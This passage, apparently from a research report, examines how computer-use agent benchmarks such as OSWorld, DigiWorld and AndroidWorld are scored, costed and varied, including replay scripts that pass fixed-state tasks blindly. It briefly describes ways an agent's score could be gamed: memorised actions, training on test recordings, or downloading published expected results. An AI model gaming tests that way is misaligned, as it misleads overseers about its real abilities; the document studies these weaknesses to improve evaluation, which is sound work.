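The labels can also mislead. At the launch of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described the model's 70.57% as a "first-attempt success rate", which sounds like the share of tasks completed in full, but it must be a partial score. In Anthropic's later retest, the model completed 39.6% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 75.4%. Steel.dev also lists the 70.57% as a partial score.

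### How much the changes to the test matter

Anthropic's second round of tests provides the best evidence of how changing the task files affects scores. Claude Opus 5 rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and Claude Fable 5 from 66.1% to 72.9%. These gains of 4.8 and 6.8 points are larger than Claude Fable 5.1's 2.5-point lead over Claude Opus 5. Comparing Claude Fable 5.1's score with the other two models' old scores would have exaggerated the improvement. Anthropic ran all three models under the same conditions and warned that the results were not directly comparable with those on earlier releases.

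The changes could have made this much difference without being unfair. Anthropic fixed the setup and grading scripts and reported the fixes to the test's developers, and a repair that lets correct work pass will raise the score of any capable agent. But a competitor that used the official files at the time would not have benefited from the fixes.

Two other differences probably matter less. The first is that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the model judge instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Model judges determine so little of the total score that even the least accurate one XLANG Lab checked could change the partial score by at most about 0.7 points. The lab did not check Claude Opus 4.8, but it would have to be much less accurate to explain a gap of several points. The second is that both Fable models received a zero on any task where Anthropic's safeguards intervened, so their scores may understate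 their abilities.

Separate teams can get similar results when they test under similar conditions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Steel.dev lists 62.6% from OpenAI and 62.7% from Snorkel AI's run. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported 55.7% and XLANG Lab reported 54.8%. This suggests that much of the disagreement over Claude Opus 5 comes from changes to the tasks and settings rather than from chance or careless testing.

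In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI compared its model with a Claude Opus 5 score that the test's developers had obtained on the offline subset with the official settings, rather than using Anthropic's modified version. GPT-6 Astra led by 72.6% to 70.2%. The comparison is still not perfectly even, because OpenAI ran its own model and reported the best result at any effort level.

Claude Opus 5 can also be used to compare the two newest models indirectly. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4 points above it in OpenAI's comparison, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points above it in Anthropic's. Claude Fable 5.1's published score is 5.3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but measured against Claude Opus 5 the two are almost level. This estimate is rough because the offline subset might favour one of the two models. A direct comparison would require both models to attempt the same release under the same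 settings, and in early December 2026 the official leaderboard listed neither.

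## Fixed starting states, memorised actions and statistical uncertainty

Self-hosted sites, stored snapshots and fixed dates make a test easier to repeat. But if every attempt at a task begins in exactly the same state, the same clicks should produce the same result, so a program could pass by repeating clicks that worked before.

Researchers who train AI models on video games faced this problem earlier. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) examines a standard set of Atari games that always unfolded the same way if the player made the same moves. An algorithm called the Brute exploited this by memorising sequences of moves. The paper's remedy, "sticky actions", makes the game sometimes repeat the player's previous move instead of the new one. This disrupts memorised sequences, but a player that responds to the screen can adjust.

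### A script that never sees the screen

In May 2026, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta tried the same trick on computer-use tests in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They recorded a leading model's actions in successful attempts. A script of about one megabyte then repeated the clicks and keystrokes in the same order, without receiving any screenshots.

| Test | Source of the recordings | Source model's score (%) | Script's score (%) |
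|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

OSWorld and the phone-agent test MobileWorld give each task one fixed starting state. DigiWorld, the Meta team's own phone test, varies the starting state, and the script failed at almost all of its tasks. It succeeded only at simple navigation, such as logging out, where the right button stays in the same place.

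For each test, the team took its recordings from the model that scored best on it. The script used one successful attempt per task, if there was one. D'Oro and colleagues do not report how many attempts they collected, although collecting more should raise the script's score. They used only 96 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks, mostly because their machines could not run the others reliably.

The script, which could not read a screen, scored about as well on OSWorld as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models of the time. The script's lead was about two tasks, which is too small to show that it was better than the model.

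### Why the script's expected score equals pass@k

D'Oro and colleagues prove that the script's expected score equals the source agent's pass@k, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts. The proof assumes that the test always starts in the same state and that the same action always has the same effect.

Suppose the source agent has probability $p_i$ of succeeding at task $i$ in any one attempt, and makes $k$ independent attempts.

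1. One attempt fails with probability $1 - p_i$.
2. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1 - p_i)^k$.
3. At least one attempt succeeds, and so provides a recording, with probability $1 - (1 - p_i)^k$.
4. If there is a recording, replaying it takes the machine through the same states to the same final state, and the script passes. If there is none, the script fails.
5. The script therefore passes task $i$ with probability $1 - (1 - p_i)^k$.

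The average over all $N$ tasks is the script's expected score, which is also the definition of pass@k for the whole test:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{script's score}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right] = \text{pass@}k$$

For example, an agent with success rates of 0.5 and 0.2 on two tasks has an average success rate of 0.35. If the agent attempts each task five times, the script has a recording of a success on the first with probability $1 - 0.5^5 = 0.97$ and on the second with probability $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$. The script's expected score is therefore 0.82, although it has no skill that the agent lacks. As the number of attempts grows, this score approaches 100%, as long as the agent has some chance of success at every task.

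In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld. It completed about 78% of the tasks in at least one run but only about 36% in all ten. In a separate set of three runs, it averaged 57.6%. If OSWorld reset perfectly, a script that replayed the successful actions from the ten runs could therefore score about 20 points above the agent's average.

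Some of that gain would come from guessing what an unclear instruction means. One OSWorld task asks the agent to add a note to a slide. Kimi K2.5 added a comment, but the scoring program checks for speaker notes. If an agent guesses correctly in one attempt out of ten, the recording preserves the correct guess. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the scoring programs require, the GPT-5 agent's average rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2% to 73.1%.

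OSWorld does not reset perfectly, so the equation holds only approximately there. The same team ran three smaller models with settings meant to make them give the same output for the same input. One of them, UI-TARS-1.5, had an average success rate of 29.0% but completed only 20.5% of the tasks in all three runs. If the environment had also behaved identically, the two figures would have been equal. Even a different time on the screen's clock might lead a model to choose a different action. That would not affect the script, but it could still fail if a window opened late or a live website changed.

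The same argument applies to ToolSandbox, which has no graphical interface. It also begins each scenario with the same databases, so a script could probably pass many of its tasks by replaying recorded tool calls and ignoring the user, except when requests depend on the current date.

### Where pass@k makes sense

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) popularised pass@k, using it for programs written by AI models. A developer can generate ten versions of a program, test each one and throw away those that fail, but nobody can take back an email that an agent has sent to the wrong customer. D'Oro and colleagues therefore argue that success in a single attempt is the right measure for computer use.

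Pass@k can still help researchers find out whether a task is within an agent's reach at all. To estimate it for one task from $n$ attempts with $c$ successes, they can calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. For example, if two of ten attempts succeed, 56 of the 252 groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into $1 - (1 - p)^5$ gives 0.67. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* advises against this shortcut because it underestimates pass@$k$ on average.

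### What the experiment shows about memorisation

The experiment shows that an OSWorld score alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent understands the screen or has memorised the right actions. A company that trained a model on successful attempts at these tasks could raise its score without making the model better at new ones. This might also happen by accident, if recordings of the tasks ended up in the training data. Epoch AI rates OSWorld's risk of such contamination as medium. It adds that an agent with internet access could find the published task files and download part of the expected result, although Epoch AI knows of no agent that has done so.

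The experiment does not show that Claude Opus 4.6 or any other model memorised OSWorld. The script passed because the researchers gave it recordings from the test. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 45.7% of DigiWorld, where recorded clicks were nearly useless, so it must have been doing more than repeating clicks. Its lower score there doesn't measure how much of OSWorld it had memorised, because DigiWorld has different tasks and runs on phones.

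Another experiment makes it unlikely that the agents simply replay memorised clicks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the appearance of OSWorld's desktop, including the wallpaper, the icons, the cursor size and the position of the dock from which users open programs, so a script that clicked on the dock's old position would miss. Kimi K2.5's average barely changed, the GPT-5 agent's fell from 57.6% to 56.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 70.2% to 67.5%. Because the averages for the changed desktop include one run on the original, the real drops are probably about 1.5 times as large, or roughly four points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

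These models were clearly not repeating fixed clicks. But the instructions and files stayed the same, so a model that had learned the solution in more general terms, such as which menu to open and which value to enter, would still have had an advantage.

### The PRISM principles

D'Oro and colleagues propose five principles, which they call PRISM, for designing tests of computer use. The table shows how they rate OSWorld and AndroidWorld, a phone test from Google.

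| Principle | What it requires | OSWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged verification | The scoring program reads the software's internal data | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic environments | Applications look and work like those people use | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity-checked configurations | A program checks that every starting state is consistent, leaves the task possible and doesn't already complete it | Partly | Partly |
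| Sandboxed execution | The test needs nothing from outside and can return exactly to any starting state | Yes | Yes |
| Multifactorial variability | Content, appearance and opening screen vary independently | No | Partly |

By the paper's own definitions, "partly" would fit OSWorld's sandboxing better than "yes". The paper describes OSWorld as running without live internet access, but some OSWorld tasks depend on live websites.

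None of the ten existing tests that D'Oro and colleagues examined met all five principles, while their own test, DigiWorld, did. DigiWorld's perfect result is not surprising, because the team designed it around the principles and also graded it. The principles can also conflict. Real applications are hard to rearrange, so the team had to build DigiWorld's 15 apps itself to control their contents and appearance. This gave up some of the realism that OSWorld gets from ordinary software.

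### How AndroidWorld and DigiWorld vary their tasks

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 task templates for 20 real phone apps. One template is an instruction to send a text message, with gaps for the phone number and the message text. A random seed, which is a number that fixes a program's random choices, determines what fills the gaps and how the phone is set up to match. The scoring program receives the same values, so it can check for the right message. Teams that use the same seed get the same tasks, and changing the seed produces new ones.

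AndroidWorld's main results all use seed 30. When Rawles and colleagues ran one of their agents with three different seeds, it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. They also ran selected tasks 20 times each. With a fixed seed, the agent failed some of these tasks every time, but it completed the same kinds of task fairly often when the seed varied and changed the details. A single seed can therefore make an agent look incapable of something it can do. Always using the same seed also makes the starting states fixed again, so replaying recorded actions would work.

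A simple script usually fails when the details of a task change. In *DeltaReplay*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded successful attempts at AndroidWorld tasks and replayed them on 22 tasks that used the same templates with different details. The script completed 2 of them, while the model that had produced the recordings completed 14.

Varying a task's details is not enough to remove the advantage of having seen its template. The team's full system follows a recording where the screen matches, replaces old names and numbers with new ones, and leaves other steps to the model. It completed 19 of the 22 tasks, with some help from AndroidWorld's task labels, which identified the recording to use, and from a language model that judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Still, an agent trained on a test's templates could score well on new versions of them but do worse on an unfamiliar kind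 of task.

DigiWorld varies more than the details of the request. It has 387 scenarios, each of which can change in four ways:

- **Task details:** the agent sends $50 to one person or $200 to another.
- **Stored data:** the user has three contacts or fifty.
- **Appearance:** the app uses a light or dark theme, with different fonts and spacing.
- **Opening screen:** the app starts on its home page or in its settings.

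Together, these produce more than 3.2 million combinations. Many other combinations would make no sense, such as a user with $20 sending $50. DigiWorld therefore runs three automatic checks before testing any agent. It fills in each task with names and records from the chosen user's data, confirms that the task is possible, and runs the scoring program on the starting state to exclude combinations where the task already counts as complete.

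Changing one of these four things shifted Claude Opus 4.6's success rate by an average of 14 to 19 points. Much of that may be chance, because an agent's results vary even when nothing changes. In the data the team used for its simulations, success rates had a standard deviation of about 19 points across versions of a scenario. After allowing for the randomness of individual attempts, the team estimated the real variation at about 5 points.

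### OSWorld tasks that change between rounds

Writing new templates by hand takes a lot of work. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-SEE, a system that uses AI to write new tasks from old ones. Agents first attempted 100 OSWorld tasks, and GPT-5.5 used records of these attempts to write a harder or broader version of each task. The process ran for four rounds. Each new task keeps the central demand of the old one and must leave the agent some steps to spare within its limit of 50.

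A new task also needs a new scoring program, which GPT-5.5 writes too. CUA-SEE checks the two together in several ways:

1. It breaks the instruction into separate requirements and links each one to data that the scoring program can read. It records any requirement that the program can't check.
2. A separate AI agent produces a correctly completed state without seeing the scoring program. This confirms that the task is possible.
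3. The scoring program must reject the untouched starting state and accept the completed one.
4. The program must also detect prepared errors that each break one requirement.
5. The agent that made the completed state and the one that wrote the scoring program review each other's work for missing or trivial checks.

The table shows average scores, which include partial credit after the original round.

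| Agent | Original tasks (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 4 (%) | Completed in full, round 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.0 | 64.8 | 53.6 | 19 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.0 | 61.2 | 49.3 | 16 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 78.0 | 61.7 | 44.6 | 13 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 73.0 | 59.5 | 46.1 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 18 |

The new tasks are harder for all five agents. CUA-SEE designed them using only the attempts of Kimi, Gemini and Seed, but Qwen and GPT-5.5 also lost 24 to 27 points between the original tasks and round 4, so the new tasks don't only target weaknesses specific to the first three agents. They also cover more of the software, with 464 distinct operations in round 4 compared with 127 in the original tasks.

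Comparisons between the agents are less reliable. GPT-5.5 had the lowest score on the original tasks but completed the most tasks in full in rounds 2 and 3. It may be better at long tasks, but it may also have an advantage because it wrote the tasks and the scoring programs.

Some scoring errors remain despite the checks. Human reviewers agreed with the scoring programs on 84% of 400 attempts by Kimi. The programs also cover only 92.5% of the requirements in a larger set of 962 generated tasks, so an agent can receive full marks for incomplete work.

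CUA-SEE doesn't prevent replay within a round, because each new task still has one starting state. A recording becomes useless only when the next round replaces the task. Researchers also can't directly compare scores from different rounds, so they have to run every agent on the same round.

### Confidence intervals for a few attempts

A single score is uncertain because tasks vary and agents behave unpredictably. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the experiment were repeated 100 times, with a 95% interval calculated each time, about 95 of the intervals should contain the true success rate.

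The most common formula for a success rate, the Wald interval, works badly with few attempts. If an agent makes $n$ attempts and succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of them, the interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of three has $\hat{p} = 1$. The square root is then 0, and the interval runs from 1 to 1, as if three successes proved that the agent could never fail.

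D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For three successes in three attempts, the top of the fraction is 1.64 ± 0.64 and the bottom is 2.28. The interval therefore runs from 1.00/2.28 to 2.28/2.28, or about 0.44 to 1, so the result is consistent with an agent that fails more than half the time. An agent that fails 20 attempts out of 20, as happened on some AndroidWorld tasks with a fixed seed, could still have a true success rate of up to 0.16.

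In simulations based on DigiWorld results, the Wald interval for three attempts contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time.

### Uncertainty across tasks and applications

The Wilson interval assumes that attempts are independent, so it can be misleading when applied to a whole test. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks 20 times each, always completing two and never completing the third. If a researcher treats this as 40 successes in 60 independent attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 54% to 77%. But the agent has faced only three tasks, and a different three might have given a very different result.

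A method called the bootstrap can account for this by simulating many repetitions of an experiment. It draws at random from the real results and can draw the same result more than once. If the researcher draws only from the attempts within each task, every repetition gives 67%, because the agent's results on each task never vary. If the researcher also draws the tasks at random, some repetitions include the failed task three times and others leave it out, so the averages range from 0% to 100%. This wide range shows that three tasks are too few for a precise estimate of the agent's success rate.

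D'Oro and colleagues use a hierarchical bootstrap, which follows the way tasks are grouped:

1. Within each app, draw scenarios at random.
2. For each scenario, draw from the versions tested, with their different details, data, appearance and opening screens.
3. For each version, draw from the agent's attempts.
4. Calculate the success rate for each app, then average the apps.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

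Averaging success rates across apps gives each app equal weight. If an agent completes 32 of 40 tasks in one app and 2 of 10 in another, it has completed 68% of the tasks, but its average across the two apps is 50%. Both figures are valid, but the first depends heavily on how many tasks the designers wrote for each app.

In the team's simulations, drawing only from the attempts gave an interval that contained the true score 17% of the time. Drawing from the versions as well raised this to 56%, and adding the scenarios raised it to 95%. On DigiWorld itself, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped widely, while GPT-5.4 was clearly behind. Since the method always keeps the same 15 apps, its intervals don't show how well an agent would do in an app outside the test.

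When two agents attempt the same tasks, or one agent attempts them under two conditions, researchers can compare the results more precisely by taking the difference in score on each task, which removes much of the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. Wang and colleagues compare rounds of CUA-SEE this way, drawing at random from the changes in each task's score.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made a similar comparison when they changed the appearance of the desktop. They counted the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs under one condition but not the other. With the changed desktop, the model lost 20 more of these tasks than it gained, a statistically significant difference, although its average score fell by less than three points.

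## Cost per task and the range of work covered

Adding tasks to a test narrows the confidence intervals on its scores and lets it sample more kinds of work. But someone has to build each task, and every developer who uses the test has to pay to run them all. As tasks have become longer and more realistic, tests have generally had fewer of them.

### Many small tasks or a few large ones

The table compares five tests. Lu and colleagues counted the tasks, tools and calls for the first three.

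| Test | Tasks | Tools or programs | Typical size of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Berkeley leaderboard | 2,000 | 1,193 tools | 0.78 tool calls |
| ToolEval | 1,625 | 3,917 tools | 1.46 tool calls |
| ToolSandbox | 1,032 | 34 tools | 3.80 tool calls |
| OSWorld | 369 | 8 main programs | 2 minutes for a person |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | 56 programs and websites | 1.6 hours for a person |

The early Berkeley leaderboard has fewer than two tasks per tool. ToolSandbox has 30 per tool if each of its 1,032 cases counts as a separate task, or about four if the cases are 129 scenarios in eight versions each.

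The desktop test OSWorld 2.0 has fewer than a third as many tasks as OSWorld, but multiplying the number of tasks by the median time per task gives about 170 hours of human work, against 11 or 12 for the original. It also uses far more software, but with less repetition. In the ranking of required software in *OSWORLD 2.0*, Chrome appears in 62 tasks, but 30 of the 56 programs and websites appear in only one. If an agent fails the only task that needs Blender, a 3D modelling program, nobody can tell whether the agent is bad at Blender or the task was unusually hard.

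### What a task costs to build

OSWorld's 369 tasks took 1,800 hours of labour, an average of 4.9 hours each. A task in a single program took 2.4 hours to make, while a task across several programs took 7.4. Checking added 1.1 hours per task.

A task that used several programs therefore took three times as long to make, and most OSWorld 2.0 tasks are of this kind. XLANG Lab does not give a total time for the new test, but two people had to complete each task from start to finish as part of the checks. At the median of 1.6 hours per person, this took more than three hours per task, not counting the time to design the task, prepare its documents and write its 27 or so checkpoints.

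Maintenance also takes labor. If the ten or so people who repaired OSWorld in 2025 worked full-time for two months, they spent roughly 3,200 hours, considerably more than it took to build the test.

### What a run costs

When OSWorld 2.0 launched, the best configuration was Claude Opus 4.8 with several actions per step, which cost about $72.40 per task in model fees. One run of all 108 tasks cost about $7,800, and averaging five runs, as Anthropic later did for Claude Fable 5.1, would have cost about $39,000. GPT-5.5 cost $25.50 per task, or about $2,750 per run, and the open-weight MiniMax M3 cost $2.40 per task, or about $260 per run.

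Newer models are much cheaper for the results they achieve. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured speed and cost on 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks. GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort earned a partial score of 75.0% for $7.39 per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort earned 59.9% for $2.91. At those rates, running all 108 tasks would cost about $800 and $310 respectively. Both agents scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 had at launch (54.8%), although the 52 tasks may be easier than the full set. These costs exclude hosting the virtual machines and any separate model calls for scoring.

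Short tasks cost far less to run than long ones. On 50 tasks from the original OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort cost $0.71 per task and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort cost $0.11, and both scored 91.6%. The price of the human labour needed to build a new task has not fallen comparably, so building tasks is likely to limit the size of these tests more than model fees do.

### What 108 tasks can resolve

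Suppose that the 108 tasks were a random sample from a much larger collection of similar work. For a completion rate of 20.6%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.206 \times 0.794}{108}} = 0.076$$

or roughly 8 points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 28%. With OSWorld's 369 tasks, the margin at the same completion rate would be about 4 points.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 7.6 points. If the two had attempted separate samples of 108 tasks, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 10 points, so the lead could have been due to chance. They attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would give a narrower margin. Even so, a lead of two or three points in binary completion means little with only 108 tasks.

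Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. For OSWorld 2.0, the team would have had to build another 324 tasks, for a total of 432, and running them all once with Claude Opus 4.8 would have cost about $31,000.

The calculation also leaves out a source of error that more tasks of the same kind would not reduce. The designers chose work that they knew about, could recreate and could score, rather than drawing tasks at random from all computer work.

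### Work that the tests leave out

Companies rarely publish complete examples of professional work because the work involves confidential data, private software or conventions that outsiders don't know. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, public material consists mostly of beginners' tutorials and isolated problems. XLANG Lab therefore relied on its own annotators for about 90% of the tasks, and around 11 came from all other sources combined.

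Each attempt to get tasks from outside the team had a different problem. Interviews with practitioners, which started from public job descriptions and AI-generated lists of operations, took too much effort to repeat on a large scale. Questionnaire respondents rarely answered the follow-up questions needed to complete their tasks. A language model's proposals did not account for other valid solutions, which left loopholes in the scoring.

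The team's background probably shaped the selection. Research, education and creative production account for more than 40% of the tasks, and many of the websites built for particular tasks involve university life, such as course planning, student registration and student insurance. XLANG Lab also matched the tasks to occupations and weighted them by total wages. Document preparation had the largest share of the value, at 23.8%, followed by software and databases at 17.8%. These figures show which occupations the tasks resemble, but not how much of each occupation's work they cover. The test has an average of only five tasks for each of its 21 subcategories.

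Some gaps in coverage come from licences and access. OSWorld's main set leaves out Windows and Microsoft Office. OSWorld 2.0 adds WPS Office, which is compatible with Microsoft's file formats, and 12 tasks need the WPS presentation program. This brings the benchmark closer to ordinary office work, but it still doesn't include the Microsoft programs.

Services that require a real account are another gap. OSWorld 2.0 replaces Chase, Salesforce and LinkedIn with imitations under other names, partly to keep agents off the real sites. To make conditions repeatable, three reviewers working with Aggarwal and colleagues checked which of the original OSWorld's 369 tasks depended on live public services and agreed to keep 295, removing about a fifth.

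The tests also cover little work that spans days or involves physical objects. ToolSandbox has no timers, and the longest tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a person about six hours. An agent never has to, for example, send a supplier a question on Monday and act on the reply on Thursday. Two tasks involve robots, but only simulated ones.

### Generating environments and tasks

Software can build environments faster than people can. CUA-Gym (2026), which is mainly for training agents, generates a task's instruction, starting state and scoring program together, and creates imitation web applications for the tasks to run in. Faulty tasks waste some training, but they directly distort test scores, so a test needs stronger evidence that each task works. CUA-SEE shows how difficult this is, since its generated scoring programs matched human reviewers on only 84% of attempts.

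Gym-Anything (2026) automatically installs and checks existing software instead of imitating it. The resulting test, CUA-World, includes programs that hand-built tests seldom include, such as hospital record systems, a network-traffic analyser and a molecule viewer. A language model scores each attempt by comparing the recorded trajectory with a checklist, so the results depend on how accurately that model judges unfamiliar software. Scores may also be close to the maximum. In runs by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7% to 94.2% on 26 of the test's tasks, depending on reasoning effort.

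*RECREATIONWORLD* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, describes a way to generate checks with less guesswork. The agent receives a working application and has to build a copy of it. Because the original is available, the test's designers can find the right result of any action by performing it there. They prepare the checks as follows:

1. AI agents explore the original and list its features, the actions that trigger them and the results.
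2. They write tests that repeat those actions and check the results, either in the software's data or in a screenshot.
3. The team runs every test on a fresh copy of the original and discards any that fail or give unstable results.
4. People review each remaining test before the team fixes the set.

The benchmark has 250 tasks, 50 each for Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. OSWorld's main set doesn't cover macOS or Windows. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 58.1%, but passed every program-based check on only 2.8% of the tasks.

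Running the tests on the original protects well against wrong reference answers, such as the incorrect median price in OSWorld. It protects less well against overly strict checks, because the original will pass a check that rejects a good copy built differently. The human review may catch some of these strict checks. GPT-6 Astra's copy of a step-counting app passed all 85 program-based checks and 34 of 35 visual ones, so an independent copy can pass nearly all the checks in at least that set.

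Although the method covers a wider range of software, every task is to rebuild an application, which narrows the range of work. The team excluded applications that depend mainly on a login or a remote service, and 44 of the 50 websites are synthetic. *RECREATIONWORLD* acknowledges that these choices limit its coverage of live services, changing outside information and interaction with real users. It also warns that models may have seen the public source code during training.

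Generated tests can also be expensive to run. On the Windows tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 cost an estimated $90.50 per task when it controlled the screen one action at a time. An interface that let it combine actions in short programs reduced this to $41.58, with similar scores. If tasks on the other platforms cost the same, one run of all 250 tasks would cost about $22,600 with the first interface or $10,400 with the second.

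### Tests written by professionals

Agents' Last Exam (2026) addresses the shortage of professional work in agent benchmarks by using tasks that experts wrote and outcomes that a program or judge can verify. Expert authorship is better evidence that the tasks are realistic than an annotator's study of tutorials, but it does not show that the scoring is accurate.

The test lets agents use commands, files, code and web services as well as the screen, and XLANG Lab reports that only 34% of the public tasks have graphical software as their main tool. A high score could therefore come mostly from skill with code. Agents may do much professional work this way, but the test gives less evidence of how well they use programs that they can operate only through windows and menus.

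### Choosing a small subset

Another way to save money is to run only some of the tasks and use them to estimate the full score. Aggarwal and colleagues choose these tasks using results from agents that have already been run on the whole benchmark. They describe each task by each agent's partial score and whether the agent completed it. Two tasks are similar if the same agents do well and badly on both.

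They then look for the subset whose mixture of results best matches that of the full test. Let $a$ be the average distance from a chosen task to a task anywhere in the test, $b$ the average distance between two chosen tasks, and $c$ the average distance between any two tasks in the test. All three averages include each task's distance of 0 from itself. With $d$ as the average distance between two different tasks, which only sets the scale, they minimise

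$$\frac{2a - b - c}{d}$$

The value of $a$ is small if the chosen tasks are close to the rest of the test. Subtracting $b$ lowers the result for a subset whose tasks differ from one another, and $c$ is the same for every subset. Suppose a test has four tasks and only one agent has been run, which completes two of them. The distance between two tasks is 1 if the agent completes one and fails the other, and 0 otherwise. For a subset with one completed and one failed task, $2a - b - c$ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, a perfect match. For a subset of the two completed tasks, the result is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

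To test the method, the team left out one agent at a time, chose a subset of tasks using the others, and compared the missing agent's score on the subset with its score on all the tasks. They looked for the smallest subset that kept the agents in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. The subsets one task smaller and one task larger also had to meet this threshold.

| Test | Tasks available | Tasks kept | Share kept |
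|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 295 | 50 | 17% |
| CUA-World | 143 | 26 | 18% |
| MyPCBench, a test on a personalised desktop | 184 | 38 | 21% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 63 | 52 | 83% |

Running only a subset of OSWorld's tasks cut the agents' total running time by 84.9%. The same method saved much less on OSWorld 2.0, where each task costs far more to run than in the original. Perhaps the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have too little in common for a few to represent the rest.

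The estimates are also imprecise. The average error in the partial score was 2.16 points with 50 OSWorld tasks, but 4.36 with 49 and 4.21 with 51. One task more or less should not double the error, so the result for 50 was probably lucky, and it is safer to expect an error of about 4 points. Choosing 50 tasks at random from different levels of difficulty gave an average error close to that, at 4.02 points. With 32 tasks, the new method did slightly better than this kind of random choice, with an error of 4.42 points against 5.08.

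The high rank correlations are less impressive than they look, because the nine agents in the OSWorld experiment ranged from a small open-weight model to Claude Sonnet 5 and were therefore easy to rank. An error of 2 to 4 points could easily reverse the order of two leading agents, and the subset has little room to separate them. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 91.6%, a gap of 0.8 points, while a single task in the subset is worth two points.

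GPT-6 Astra attempted each of the 50 tasks five times at low effort and received the same score every time on 48 of them, so any difference in score between such agents comes from a few tasks.

A subset of tasks that predicts an agent's overall score still loses most of the detail about particular kinds of work. The 50 OSWorld tasks include three for the VLC media player and only one for the operating system, so they can't show that an agent has become worse at managing files.

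Several other papers, including tinyBenchmarks (2024), shorten tests with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. A simple version of this did worst in the comparison on 32 OSWorld tasks, with an average error of 8.08 points. But it had only eight agents to learn from in each trial, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would do with more data. PACE (2026) instead predicts agents' scores from cheap tests that involve no environment. This relies on the skills those tests measure continuing to improve alongside the skills agents need in an environment. If a new model became better at answering questions but no better at recovering from a wrong click, PACE would predict an improvement that would not appear in a stateful test.

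## Whether realistic tests measure and predict real use

A test can run on real software and still not measure what its name suggests. WebVoyager uses live websites, but in *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a simple agent that could only search Google and open one of the results, and it completed 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks. About half of the tasks therefore required hardly any use of the websites.

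### What an OSWorld score measures

Epoch AI looked for a similar weakness in its review of OSWorld. Its two reviewers also sorted the tasks by how much graphical work they require, and the published percentages reflect how often the reviewers agreed.

About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In one, the user wants to force-quit a frozen LibreOffice Writer from the command line. In a further 30%, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the graphical work. In one of these, the user wants each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet filled with the value from the cell above. An agent could check the screen to see which file is open, then fill the cells with a short script.

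Epoch AI found that agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than agents limited to the screen. It also saw Claude Sonnet 4, which had no such tool, install software for editing spreadsheets by script. It did not count how often agents take such shortcuts.

Someone who wants a spreadsheet filled in may not care whether the agent clicks or writes code. On this view, scripting is how capable agents work, so a test that banned it would be less realistic. But many people understand "computer use" as operating windows and menus, and some software can only be used that way. For them, a score that agents can earn by scripting doesn't measure computer use.

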